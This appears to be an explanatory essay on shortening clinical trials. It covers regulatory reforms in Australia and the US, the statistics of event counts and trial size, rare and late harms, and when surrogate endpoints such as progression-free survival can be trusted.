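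Other advantages are also hard to copy. The epidemic sent thousands of suitable patients to hospital within weeks. Dexamethasone already had a known safety record and a supply chain, so the team could skip the early phases that a new drug needs. But doctors also learn within weeks what happens to most patients with sepsis or severe pneumonia, so trials for those conditions could use much of the same design.

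### Australia's notification scheme

Teslo's model for faster early trials is Australia, where a company can usually begin without the national regulator's permission. The regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), runs two schemes for trials of unapproved products. The TGA has to approve the use of the product under the Clinical Trial Approval scheme, but the company or institution responsible for the trial only has to notify the TGA under the Clinical Trial Notification scheme.

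An ethics committee must approve every trial under either scheme. According to Monash Health's *Cheat Sheet for research conducted under the Clinical Trial Notification (CTN) scheme* (2025), the sponsor notifies the TGA only after the committee has approved the trial and the hospital has then authorised it at its own site. Barwon Health, another public hospital service, says the TGA reviews none of the trial's data and acknowledges the notification within ten days. Foreign companies need a local partner, because the TGA's *Clinical Trial Notification (CTN) form user guide* (2024) requires the sponsor to be an Australian entity.

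The scientific review still takes place, but the ethics committee does it, with help from its own clinicians and toxicologists. The regulator can inspect a trial and stop it if it is unsafe. Teslo wants the United States to adopt this arrangement for most first tests of conventional drugs, and to keep closer federal control of riskier products such as new gene therapies. She reports, based on informal interviews with people in the industry, that Australian sites start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast as American ones.

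According to HHS, Australian trials can begin within 70 days of the final plan, although the department also says that opening a site takes 6 to 12 weeks, or up to 84 days. HHS considers the FDA's 30-day review before the first human trial comparable with Australia. The long delays in the United States come before that review, when companies take 380 days on average from requesting a first meeting with the FDA to submitting the application, and after it, when ethics review and contracts can add up to 13 months.

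So replacing permission with notification would directly save a month at most. Most of the gain would have to come from asking companies for less data beforehand and signing contracts faster. Some of the 380 days are spent on work that would be needed anywhere, such as safety tests in animals.

The savings add up when one trial has to follow another. Suppose that AI designs a drug, uses the results of a six-month human trial to improve it, and repeats this until it has tested three drugs. In the United States, with 30 days of FDA review and the full 13 months for ethics review and contracts, each round takes 20 months and all three take five years. At the Australian pace of 70 days, each round takes a little over eight months and all three take about two years. This compares a bad American case with a good Australian one, and it leaves out the preparation before each application. But it shows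 why Teslo thinks that reform would most help trials whose results are used to improve the next drug.

### What the US government changed in 2026

The American measures of 2026 deal mostly with the same early stages. HHS published *Operation Trialblazer* in June, partly because China and Australia were drawing early trials away from the United States. At the same time, the FDA explained which manufacturing data a company needs before its first human trial. Some companies had submitted far more than necessary, and the agency estimates that they could save 6 to 12 months.

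In September the FDA opened a pilot for applications to begin human tests. Companies prepare the application with a research institution, and the agency reviews each part as it arrives instead of waiting for the complete file. The FDA (2026) hopes to find problems earlier and so put fewer trials on hold. It took applications until 30 October, and its acting commissioner reported strong public interest, according to RAPS's *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot*.

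An earlier initiative, from April, aimed to get results to the regulator sooner. The FDA announced two trials that send it safety signals and results while they are still running. AstraZeneca's is a phase 2 trial in mantle cell lymphoma, and Amgen's is an early trial in small cell lung cancer. The agency had already received and checked data from AstraZeneca's trial. It planned a larger pilot for the summer, with participants to be chosen in August. The eventual aim is to run the phases as one continuous trial, without the usual pauses between them. Removing those pauses would shorten the process, although tumours would take just as long to respond to treatment.

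The measures announced on 30 September came from HHS and its research funding agency, ARPA-H, rather than from the FDA. *HHS kicks off new programs to speed clinical trials* (Jensen, 2026) describes a five-year programme called Surpass, which will fund proposals for turning separate trials into a continuous learning system. ARPA-H also started three projects to speed up enrolment, build a national data network and give patients a larger role in research. Neither Surpass nor these projects can shorten a trial until the teams have built something that works.

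Some of the most important reforms were also still to come. BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) reported in June that the plan to let one ethics board approve an industry trial for every participating hospital needs formal rulemaking, which can take more than a year. That reform would address the 13 months spent on ethics review and contracts.

For late-stage trials, the FDA revised its draft guidance on platform trials, the design that RECOVERY used. It also moved in February from requiring two late-stage trials to requiring one, according to BioSpace's *HHS debuts unprecedented initiative to restore American leadership in clinical trials*, and draft guidance in June described when one rigorous trial with supporting evidence may be enough.

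Dropping one of two trials is the only change on the list that could remove years of follow-up. It saves five years if a company would otherwise have run two five-year trials one after the other. But companies often run them side by side, and then dropping one saves money and requires fewer patients but saves hardly any time. It also weakens protection against chance results, since a second trial would often have exposed a false positive in the first.

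## Whether larger trials and stronger treatments can replace years of follow-up

A late-stage trial can take five years if it depends on counting heart attacks or fractures. Many such trials are *event-driven*, which means they end when a set number of outcomes has occurred, not on a set date. Enrolling more people can shorten them, because 35,000 people will have a given number of heart attacks sooner than 7,000 will. These trials can run late if events occur more slowly than planned, as they did in Lp(a)HORIZON, a large heart trial.

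### How many events a trial needs

In a trial with two equal groups, each heart attack is like a coin toss. If the drug is useless, the heart attack is equally likely to occur in either group. If the drug lowers the rate by a fifth (a hazard ratio of 0.8), about 44% of heart attacks occur in the treated group and 56% in the control group. The trial has to record enough heart attacks to distinguish this slightly unfair coin from a fair one.

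Statisticians work with the natural logarithm of the hazard ratio, ln HR, which is zero when a drug does nothing. After D events, divided about evenly between the groups, the estimate of ln HR has a random error of about 2 ÷ √D. The trial will detect the effect reliably if the true ln HR lies z1 + z2 such errors away from zero. Here z1 depends on how often the organisers will accept a false positive, and z2 on the statistical power they want. Solving for D gives:

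Events needed ≈ 4(z1 + z2)² ÷ (ln HR)²

This is Schoenfeld's formula for equal groups; *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* gives the general version. With the usual 5% false-positive rate, z1 is 1.96, and for 80% power, z2 is 0.84, so the numerator is about 31.4. The logarithm of a hazard ratio of 0.8 is −0.223, and its square is 0.0498, so the trial needs about 630 events.

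| Hazard ratio | Events for 80% power | Events for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2,830 | 3,790 |
| 0.8 | 630 | 840 |
| 0.75 | 380 | 510 |
| 0.7 | 250 | 330 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 87 |

*An approach to trial design and analysis* lists almost the same numbers for hazard ratios from 0.7 to 0.8. Because the formula squares the logarithm of the hazard ratio, a trial of a drug that halves the event rate needs only about a tenth as many events as a trial of one that lowers it by a fifth. This supports Amodei's argument that powerful drugs would get through trials quickly.

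### Trading participants for years

Events accumulate roughly in proportion to the number of people and the time:

Events ≈ participants × yearly rate × years

Suppose that 2% of untreated people have a heart attack each year and that a drug reduces this to 1.6%. The average across two equal groups is 1.8%. To record 630 events, the trial needs 630 ÷ 0.018 = 35,000 *person-years*, where one person-year is one person observed for one year. A trial of a drug that halved the rate would need about 4,300 person-years.

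| Follow-up per person | Participants, hazard ratio 0.8 | Participants, hazard ratio 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 7,000 | 870 |
| 1 year | 35,000 | 4,300 |
| 6 months | 70,000 | 8,700 |
| 1 month | 420,000 | 52,000 |

These figures assume that everyone joins on the same day and nobody drops out. VESALIUS-CV, the evolocumab trial in people who had never had a heart attack or stroke, took from June 2019 to November 2021 to enroll 12,257 participants at 774 sites in 33 countries, or about 410 a month. At that pace, enrolling 35,000 people would take seven years.

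The organisers would not need all 35,000, because early participants would be having heart attacks while others were still joining. If enrolment continued at 410 a month until the 630th event, the trial would end after about 3.8 years with about 18,500 people. A trial that stopped enrolling at 7,000 would take 5.7 years, so the extra 11,500 people would shorten it by just under two years.

Faster recruitment would save more time. When enrolment continues until the trial ends, the trial's length falls with the square root of the recruitment rate, so enrolling people four times as fast would halve it. Recruitment can be sped up, and for rare outcomes this also shortens the wait for events.

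### The COVID-19 vaccine trial

Using a larger trial to shorten follow-up worked very well in the Pfizer-BioNTech trial, the first large trial of an mRNA vaccine to report results. (An mRNA vaccine gives cells the genetic instructions for making a piece of the virus, which the immune system learns to recognise.) From 27 July 2020, investigators at 152 sites randomly assigned 43,548 people to receive two injections of vaccine or placebo, three weeks apart. The main analysis counted COVID-19 cases starting a week after the second injection. By mid-November there were 8 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, a reduction of 95%. The companies applied for emergency authorisation on 20 November, less than four months after the first participants joined (FDA, 2020).

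The main analysis covered about 36,500 people with no sign of earlier infection. Their follow-up totaled about 4,400 person-years, or roughly six and a half weeks each. In the placebo group, COVID-19 occurred at a rate of 73 cases per 1,000 people a year, nearly five times the rate of the main outcome in the placebo group of VESALIUS-CV.

The vaccine trial's advantage came from the size of the effect as well as from how common the infection was. At the VESALIUS-CV rate, 4,400 person-years would have produced about 60 events, and a trial of a drug with evolocumab's 25% reduction needs 380. The vaccine's effect was so large that six cases, all in the placebo group, would have been enough to rule out a useless vaccine by the usual standard. If the vaccine did nothing and the groups were equal in size, six cases would all fall in the same group only about 3% of the time. The investigators planned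 for many more cases because they could not know the effect in advance and had to show that the vaccine prevented more than 30% of cases.

The vaccine also worked quickly. The two groups began to diverge 12 days after the first injection. If protection had taken a year to develop, adding more volunteers would not have produced the result by November.

The large number of volunteers also could not show how long protection would last, so the investigators had to wait to find out. *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine through 6 Months* (2021) notes that nobody had data beyond two months after vaccination when regulators first authorised the vaccine. The longer follow-up showed efficacy falling from 96% in the first two months to 84% after four months.

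### When the benefit comes late

The arithmetic so far treats one person observed for five years as equivalent to five people observed for one. This is true only if the treatment works as well from the first day as it does later. Suppose the drug in the worked example has no effect for a year and then lowers the rate by a fifth. Events in the first year would be equally common in both groups and would dilute the difference that appears later.

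| Follow-up per person | Participants if the benefit is immediate | Participants if it starts after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 35,000 | No number is enough |
| 2 years | 17,500 | 74,000 |
| 5 years | 7,000 | 11,000 |

A better statistical test can recover some of the loss, although no test can detect a benefit that has not begun. *An approach to trial design and analysis* proposes a joint test for both constant effects and effects that change over time. If the effect turns out to be constant, the joint test needs about 20% more events than the standard test.

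Cholesterol drugs have a delay of this kind, probably because fatty deposits build up in the arteries over decades. FOURIER, the earlier large trial of evolocumab, enrolled 27,564 people who already had diseased arteries, most of whom had had a heart attack or stroke. The drug reduced the combined rate of cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke by 16% in the first year and by 25% after that. By the events formula, a trial needs about 1,030 events to detect a 16% reduction with 80% power, and about 380 to detect a 25% reduction. A one-year trial would therefore have needed nearly three times as many events as a trial in which the drug had its full effect from the start.

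Deaths differed more between the two evolocumab trials. VESALIUS-CV followed its participants for about twice as long, but FOURIER had more than twice as many participants, so total follow-up in person-years was similar.

| | FOURIER | VESALIUS-CV |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 27,564 | 12,257 |
| Median follow-up | 2.2 years | 4.6 years |
| Person-years (approximate) | 61,000 | 56,000 |
| Deaths on evolocumab | 444 | 434 |
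| Deaths on placebo | 426 | 539 |
| Hazard ratio for death | 1.04 | 0.80 |

If people and years were interchangeable, the two trials should have been about equally likely to detect an effect on deaths. FOURIER found none, while in VESALIUS-CV the death rate was 20% lower on the drug. Erin Bohula, who led the analysis, told a conference that the death curves separated only after about a year and a half, as in statin trials, according to Cardiovascular News' *Evolocumab cuts MACE risk, even in patients with no prior events*. Most of FOURIER's follow-up would have fallen within that period or soon after.

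The comparison is only suggestive, because the trials enrolled different people. The result on deaths in VESALIUS-CV is also exploratory. The investigators had agreed to test outcomes in a fixed order and stop at the first failure. Deaths from coronary heart disease came earlier in that order, and the drug had no clear effect on them. An editorial quoted in ACC's *VESALIUS-CV* nevertheless called the lower number of deaths "likely to reflect a true signal".

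Only 39 of the 105 fewer deaths on evolocumab were cardiovascular, which gives some reason for caution. A cholesterol drug has no obvious way of preventing the other 66, so chance or errors in recording the cause of death may explain part of the difference. The change over time within FOURIER is better evidence of a lag because it does not depend on comparing two populations.

Cancer screening has a much longer lag, because it finds tumours that would not have killed anyone for years. *Time lag to benefit after screening for breast and colorectal cancer* (Lee et al., 2013) pooled the results of screening trials. On average, it took 10.7 years to prevent one breast cancer death per 1,000 women screened, and 10.3 years to prevent one bowel cancer death per 1,000 people screened. Preventing one death per 5,000 took 3.0 years for breast cancer and 4.8 years for bowel cancer. A very large trial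 could therefore detect a benefit several years earlier than a smaller one, but it would still take a decade to show how many lives screening saves.

### Rare harms and late harms

Trials also have to look for harms, including rare ones. If a side effect affects each person with a small probability p, the chance that none of n people has it is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. So a trial that finds no cases among n people can rule out, with 95% confidence, only risks above about 3/n.

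*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this *rule of three* for groups of more than 30 people. It also advises asking how thoroughly and for how long the investigators looked for the harm. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulators also want companies to use the rule when a side effect is discovered only after a drug is on sale. Using it this way can make a harm seem more common than it is, because 3/n is an upper limit, not an estimate.

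For long-term drugs treating conditions that are not life-threatening, FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) generally recommends data on 1,500 people, with 300 to 600 taking the drug for six months and 100 for a year. If none of the 1,500 has a particular side effect, it could still affect up to one person in 500. Only the 100 people treated for a year could reveal a harm that appears towards the end of that year, and if none of them has it, the risk could still be as high as 3%. The agency accepts that no amount of pre-approval data can reveal every harm.

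About 19,000 people in the vaccine group of the Pfizer-BioNTech trial had a median of two months' follow-up. A side effect that none of them had in that time could still have affected one person in 6,300. Inflammation of the heart muscle or its lining is much rarer. For the 2023–24 version of the mRNA vaccines, the FDA (2025) estimates about 8 cases per million doses in the week after an injection, and 27 per million among males aged 12 to 24. Even at the higher rate, a trial would need about 111,000 doses in young males for a 95% chance of seeing one case, and many more to distinguish vaccine-related cases from those that occur without a vaccine. But because the harm appears within days, researchers can detect it quickly in a large enough population, and the vaccines have carried a warning since 2021.

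A one-year trial cannot reveal a harm that takes ten years to appear, however many people it enrolls. A million people observed for one year provide a million person-years, all from the first year of treatment. If none of them had the harm, the rule of three would limit the risk in that year to about three in a million, but the data would not limit the risk in the tenth year.

Diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic oestrogen that doctors began giving to pregnant women in the 1940s, caused a rare vaginal cancer in some of their daughters. In 1971, Arthur Herbst and colleagues in Boston reported eight cases of the cancer in women aged 15 to 22, seven of whose mothers had taken the drug during pregnancy. A trial could not have detected these cancers until the daughters had grown up, however many mothers it had enrolled.

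Stronger treatments can make the safety problem worse, because they allow smaller trials. In the worked example, a one-year trial of a drug that halves the rate needs 4,300 people, of whom 2,150 take the drug. If none of them has a certain side effect, the risk could still be as high as about one in 700. With the weaker drug, 17,500 people would take it in a one-year trial, and the risk could be no higher than about one in 5,800. A company with a very effective drug might prove its benefit quickly and still have to continue the trial to check its safety.

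### Choosing patients, stopping early and sharing a control group

Organisers can also raise the yearly rate of events by enrolling people at high risk. In FOURIER, cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke occurred at about 30 per 1,000 people a year. The rate of nearly the same outcome in VESALIUS-CV was 16 per 1,000, although participants needed at least one extra risk factor, such as smoking or being 65 or over. A trial in people like FOURIER's participants therefore needs about half as many person-years as one in people like VESALIUS-CV's to record the same number of events.

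The gain is larger still in severe disease. *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* plans a trial modelled on a heart failure study, with death or a stay in hospital as the outcome. The trial needs 1,156 events to detect a hazard ratio of about 0.85. About 54% of the patients would have an event during follow-up, so about 2,140 patients would be enough. In a population like that of VESALIUS-CV, where 6.4% had the main outcome, the same number of events would require about 18,000 people.

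The disadvantage is that the result applies only to the kind of people who took part. FOURIER reported in 2017 that evolocumab helped people with established disease. It remained uncertain until VESALIUS-CV reported in November 2025 whether the drug also helped people who had never had a heart attack or stroke.

Stopping early saves time when a treatment turns out to be stronger than expected. An independent committee looks at the results before the planned end and can stop the trial if the benefit is already clear. Planners who assumed a hazard ratio of 0.8 would wait for 630 events, but if the true ratio were 0.7, about 250 would give the same power. However, each extra look increases the risk of a false positive, from 5% with one look at the usual threshold to about 8% with two and about 14% with five. Committees therefore require stronger evidence to stop early, which reduces the time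 saved.

Stopping a trial early also loses information about later effects. The VESALIUS-CV committee made one planned check of the drug's benefit, and the trial ran to its full length. About halfway through, it had recorded 380 events, enough for 80% power to detect the effect it eventually found. Stopping then might have answered the main question roughly two years sooner, but most of the evidence on deaths would have been lost. The investigators in the vaccine trial had planned to observe both groups for two years, but once a vaccine was available, they could not ethically leave the placebo group unvaccinated for that long.

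A *multi-arm trial* tests several treatments against one control group. Testing four drugs this way takes five groups of patients, instead of the eight needed for four separate trials. If patients arrive at the same rate, the organisers can fill five groups in five-eighths of the time. Each drug still needs its full follow-up, but four drugs with five years of follow-up each could be finished in about five years, instead of the 20 needed to test them one after another. RECOVERY used a shared control group.

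Sharing a control group among several drugs creates a statistical problem. When the organisers publish the result for one drug, they also reveal how the control group is faring while the other drugs are still being compared with it. They might then change the rest of the trial in response. *Impact of Information Leakage in Platform Trials With Survival Endpoints* examines how such leaks affect the rate of false positives. A multi-arm trial also does not help when the development of each drug depends on the results of the one before.

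### Which natural delays size can overcome

Larger trials can largely overcome only one of the four natural causes of delay, which is that outcomes are rare. If the treatment acts quickly and there are enough patients, a larger trial can cut the wait for events from years to months. The main obstacles are then recruitment and money.

A larger experiment averages out background variation only when that variation differs from one participant or plot to the next. Differences between patients average out in a large trial. But a drought affects every plot in a region, so ecologists who add plots there still learn only how their treatment works in a dry year. Climate scientists can observe only one Earth, so they cannot average out its fluctuations by adding replicates.

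Where researchers can run an experiment only once a year, a larger team can test several designs in the same season, but not designs that depend on that season's results.

Larger trials help least when a disease progresses slowly, although careful recruitment can shorten the wait. If researchers enrol people whose disease is already well advanced, much of the process has happened before the trial begins. Someone who joins an Alzheimer's trial 15 years after a first positive amyloid scan may be within ten years of end-stage dementia. But such a trial tests the drug late in the disease, so a treatment that works only in the first few years would appear to fail. To measure that treatment's effect on dementia itself, researchers would have to enrol people early and wait, however many took part.

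## How a surrogate endpoint is validated and how it can mislead

Alzheimer's disease progresses slowly, so a trial could finish much earlier if it used a surrogate endpoint, such as the amount of amyloid in the brain, instead of waiting for dementia. But researchers need other trials to find out whether they can trust the surrogate.

### Why a good predictor can be a poor surrogate

Some breast cancer patients take drugs before surgery to shrink the tumour. If no invasive cancer remains in the removed tissue, doctors call this a *pathological complete response*. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses a pooled analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 such patients. Those with a complete response had a recurrence, progression or death at less than half the rate of the others (hazard ratio 0.44). Yet treatments that produced more complete responses did not reliably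 prevent more of these events. A treatment's effect on the response rate explained only 3% of the variation between trials in long-term benefit.

One explanation is that patients with less dangerous tumours are more likely both to respond and to live long. Response helps identify those patients, but a drug that produces more responses does not make anyone's tumour less dangerous. Another is that if doctors give stronger treatment after surgery to patients without a complete response, those patients may live as long as the patients who had one, and the survival figures then no longer show a real advantage of the first drug.

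Statisticians therefore distinguish *individual-level surrogacy*, where the marker predicts how patients fare, from *trial-level surrogacy*, where a treatment's effect on the marker predicts its effect on the clinical endpoint. Medical records of millions of patients could establish individual-level surrogacy, but establishing trial-level surrogacy requires several randomised trials that measured both the marker and the clinical endpoint.

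### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first influential definition of a valid surrogate, which requires that a test for whether the treatment affects the surrogate also be a valid test for whether it affects the clinical endpoint. *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) sets out the conditions that follow from this definition. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true, clinical endpoint, and let f(T | Z) be the distribution of T among patients who received treatment Z.

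- The treatment affects the surrogate: f(S | Z) ≠ f(S)
- The treatment affects the clinical endpoint: f(T | Z) ≠ f(T)
- The surrogate predicts the clinical endpoint: f(T | S) ≠ f(T)
- Among patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no further difference: f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S)

The last condition requires the whole effect of the treatment to pass through the surrogate. The main objection to the criteria is that few treatments act in only one way, and no trial can prove that the effect outside the surrogate is exactly zero.

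Buyse and Molenberghs used a trial of interferon for macular degeneration, an eye disease, to examine whether losing two lines on a reading chart by six months could stand in for losing three lines by one year. Interferon was harmful: 54% of patients on it lost three lines, compared with 38% on placebo. Among patients who had lost two lines by six months, 81% on interferon and 79% on placebo lost three lines by one year. Among those who had not, the figures were 23% and 14%. That second gap could easily be chance in a group of 105 people, so the data are consistent with the last condition, but also with a sizeable effect that the six-month measurement misses. A surrogate passes this test most easily in a small trial, because a small trial is the least able to detect a remaining effect.

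Later statisticians relaxed the condition and estimated the proportion of the treatment's effect that the surrogate explains. Buyse and Molenberghs point out that this works only when the effect on the clinical endpoint is overwhelmingly clear, which is rare. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that there is also a causal problem, because comparing patients with the same marker value is not equivalent to holding the marker fixed by experiment. A treated patient may have reached that value from a much worse starting point than an untreated one.

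### Validation across many trials

Researchers now usually validate a surrogate by comparing results across completed trials, without having to establish how the treatment works. They plot each trial as a point, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate on the horizontal axis and its effect on the clinical endpoint on the vertical axis. If the points lie close to a line, researchers can use the line to predict the clinical effect in a new trial that has measured only the surrogate.

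Suppose that six trials of similar drugs measured a blood marker after one year and heart attacks over five years. (The numbers are invented.)

| Trial | Reduction in marker | Reduction in heart attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 0% |
| B | 10% | 9% |
| C | 15% | 9% |
| D | 20% | 13% |
| E | 25% | 21% |
| F | 30% | 20% |

The best-fitting line is:

Reduction in heart attacks = 0.8 × reduction in marker − 2

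The *trial-level R²* is the share of the variation in clinical benefit that the line explains. The squared distances of the six results from their average of 12% add up to 308, and their squared distances from the line add up to 28. So R² is 1 − 28/308, or 0.91.

A high R² does not say how large an effect on the marker is large enough. The line predicts some benefit for any drug that lowers the marker by more than 2.5%, but a new trial could fall well below the line. The *surrogate threshold effect* allows for this. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe it as the smallest effect on the surrogate from which one can conclude that the treatment also works on the clinical endpoint. To calculate it, statisticians put a 95% prediction interval around the line and find where its lower edge rises above zero. For a marker reduction of x, the interval extends above and below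 the line by:

t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² ÷ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here n is the number of trials, x̄ is their average marker reduction (17.5) and s is the typical distance of a trial from the line (2.65 percentage points). The multiplier t depends on the number of trials and is 2.78 for six. At a marker reduction of 12%, the line predicts 7.6% fewer heart attacks, give or take 8.2, so the drug might do harm. At 13% it predicts 8.4% fewer, give or take 8.1, so the threshold is about 13%.

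Now a company tests a new drug of the same kind for one year. The marker falls by 18%, with a 95% confidence interval of 15% to 21%. Even the lower limit is above the threshold, and the line predicts 12% fewer heart attacks, with a range of 4% to 20%. The company has a good case for approval without the five-year trial. A second drug lowers the marker by 10%. The line predicts 6% fewer heart attacks, but the range runs from 2% more to 14% fewer, so this drug still needs the five-year trial.

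The decision depends heavily on how widely the trials scatter around the line. If the six trials lay twice as far from the same line, R² would be 0.71, which may still look good, but the threshold would rise to 23% and the first drug would no longer meet it. If 24 trials showed the original pattern instead of six, the threshold would fall to about 9%. Real analyses also have to allow for random error in each trial's results, which this example ignores.

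Some surrogates pass this kind of test. Buyse and colleagues describe eight trials, with 21,480 patients, of drugs given after surgery for HER2-positive breast cancer, a type with too much of a growth-signalling protein. The drugs' effect on disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, explained 85% of the variation in their effect on survival. It took about six years for a fifth of the patients to have a recurrence or die, but 13 years for a fifth to die, so using the surrogate could halve the wait.

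### How surrogates fail

A perfect surrogate carries the whole effect of the treatment:

Treatment → marker → outcome

Fleming and Powers (2012), in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, collect cases in which the real diagram was different. Sometimes the marker is not on the causal path at all, and only shares a cause with the outcome:

Disease → marker
Disease → outcome
Treatment → marker

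Pregnant women with HIV are more likely to infect their babies if they have few CD4 cells, a type of immune cell. But the amount of virus in the blood drives both the cell count and the risk to the baby. A drug that raised the cell count late in pregnancy, without reducing the virus, would improve the marker but not change the baby's risk.

A marker can also lie on the path and still mislead, because the treatment does something else as well:

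Treatment → marker → outcome
Treatment → other effect → outcome

The other effect may be harmful, as it probably was with the heart-rhythm drugs in the CAST trial, or it may be the main benefit. Interferon reduced serious infections by 70% in people with chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited immune disorder, but it had no detectable effect on how well their cells killed bacteria. The investigators had seriously considered using bacterial killing as the main endpoint to make the trial smaller and shorter. If they had, they would probably have rejected an effective drug.

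In other cases, the marker captures only part of the disease:

Disease → process the marker measures → outcome
Disease → process it does not measure → outcome

A Swedish trial compared two whooping cough vaccines. One produced more of two leading antibodies but prevented 58% of cases, while the other prevented 85%. The second vaccine probably protected better because it triggered immune responses against other parts of the bacterium, which the two antibody tests did not measure.

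Finally, the diagram may be right but the effect too small or too late:

Treatment → small or late change in marker → little change in outcome

Doctors give clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack to restore blood flow to the heart. An hour after treatment, 51% of patients on a new drug, reteplase, had normal flow, compared with 37% on the older alteplase. But in a trial of 15,000 patients, death rates within 30 days were almost the same, at 7.43% with reteplase and 7.22% with alteplase. Fleming and Powers looked back at the earlier data and found that at 30 minutes, only 27% of patients on reteplase had normal flow, compared with 39% on alteplase. Blood flow was a sensible marker, but nobody knew how much flow patients needed, or how soon.

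### When the marker improves and patients do worse

The *surrogate paradox* occurs when a treatment harms patients even though it improves a marker associated with better health. The Normal Hematocrit trial tested higher doses of an anaemia drug in 1,233 people with kidney failure. In both the higher-dose and lower-dose groups, the risk of death was about 30% lower for every ten-point increase in hematocrit (the percentage of blood made up of red cells). The higher dose raised hematocrit, but the rate of death or heart attack rose by 30%, at least partly because the drug promoted blood clots.

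The paradox can occur without a side effect. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) notes that it can occur even if the treatment improves the marker on average and the marker improves health on average. Suppose that a drug improves the marker in 60 of 100 patients and worsens it in the other 40, but only those 40 depend on the marker for their health. The drug then harms 40 people and helps nobody, even though both averages are favourable.

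*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule the paradox out:

- Patients with better marker values have better outcomes, whichever treatment they receive.
- The treatment shifts the whole distribution of marker values in the right direction, and not only the average.
- At any given marker value, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones.

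A one-year trial can check the second condition. Checking the third requires clinical outcomes for the new drug, which the company hoped to avoid waiting for. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) therefore estimates how far the relationship seen in an old study could change before a good result on the marker in a new study became misleading. This estimate is a measure of risk, and researchers still have to judge how large a change is plausible.

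### Why a new mechanism starts the wait again

Every point on the plot is a trial that ran until patients had heart attacks or died. A surrogate therefore saves no time in testing the first treatments for a disease. If six five-year trials validate a one-year marker, five later drugs developed one after another would need five years of follow-up in total instead of 25. A validated surrogate saves far more time over a chain of dependent experiments than in a single trial.

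A surrogate validated with earlier drugs is reliable for later ones only if the drugs are similar. Even blood pressure, one of the best surrogates in medicine, needed separate checks for each class of drug, since each class might have different side effects. According to Fleming and Powers, the FDA's advisers considered evidence in 2005 from trials with a total of 500,000 patients. A drug's effect on blood pressure predicted its effect on strokes very well, on heart attacks less well and on heart failure poorly.

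A surrogate that works for one class of drugs can mislead when developers apply it to another, as happened with torcetrapib. Statins lower LDL cholesterol and prevent heart attacks. Torcetrapib, which works by a different mechanism, lowered LDL further when patients took it with a statin, and also substantially raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol. Investigators stopped a trial of the combination early because more patients were dying on it than on the statin alone. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, which may explain the extra deaths. No number of statin trials could have revealed this side effect, because statins do not raise blood pressure.

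### Progression-free survival in two cancers

*Progression-free survival* is the time until a patient's tumour grows or the patient dies. Cancer researchers often use it in place of overall survival. The Institute for Progress calls it highly predictive in advanced colorectal cancer but of little validity in breast cancer. The FDA approved bevacizumab for breast cancer based on progression-free survival, but the approval ended after later studies showed no effect on survival.

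The colorectal result has weakened over time. Buyse and colleagues cite an early analysis of 10 trials (1,744 patients) with a trial-level R² of 0.98, and a later analysis of 22 trials (16,762 patients) with an R² of 0.46. They attribute such declines partly to better treatments for patients whose tumours have started to grow again. The more those later treatments prolong life, the less survival depends on the drug that the trial tested. So a surrogate can lose its validity even when the biology of the disease and the drug under test stay the same.

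In breast cancer, even the time until the disease progresses a second time, on the next treatment, correlates only moderately with overall survival. *Progression-free survival 2 (PFS2) as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival (OS)* reports an R² of 0.51 across 15 trials. In a check on nine trials, using early PFS2 reports and long-term survival data, R² was 0.31, and the data were compatible with no relationship at all. The correlation is probably limited because many patients live for a long time after their cancer first progresses and receive several more treatments.

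By these figures, the later colorectal trials are much closer to breast cancer than the contrast between the two diseases suggests. Averages over a whole disease can also hide differences between drugs. *Bayesian hierarchical meta‐analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships* uses 101 colorectal trials covering five classes of treatment, and lets the surrogate relationship differ between classes. Belin, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials*, conclude that researchers have to validate progression-free survival separately for each disease and each intervention.

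### What causal knowledge and AI could change

AI could help most where long trials have finished but nobody has analysed them together. The Institute for Progress cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogates used in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, no published analysis had compared a treatment's effect on the surrogate with its effect on patients across trials. Of the other 15, only three showed consistently strong associations. An AI system could go through old trial records quickly, but Teslo warns that companies hold the data separately and have little reason to pay for a surrogate that competitors could also use.

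Machine learning can also combine several measurements into one surrogate, which might help when a single marker captures only part of a disease. In *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices*, Stijven and Gilbert (2025) tried this on six sets of COVID-19 vaccine trial results, from about 109,000 people who had not had the virus before. They trained models to predict each person's risk of infection from antibody levels, age and other characteristics, then compared the average predicted risk in the vaccine and placebo groups.

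The correlation between effects on the marker and effects on infection was 0.47 for antibodies that block the original strain. Adjusting the antibody levels for the variants circulating during each trial raised it to 0.77, and the predictive models raised it to 0.88. The flexible machine-learning model did no better than a standard statistical one. Accounting for the variants seems to have helped more than the choice of algorithm, but all of these figures are very uncertain because they are based on only six results.

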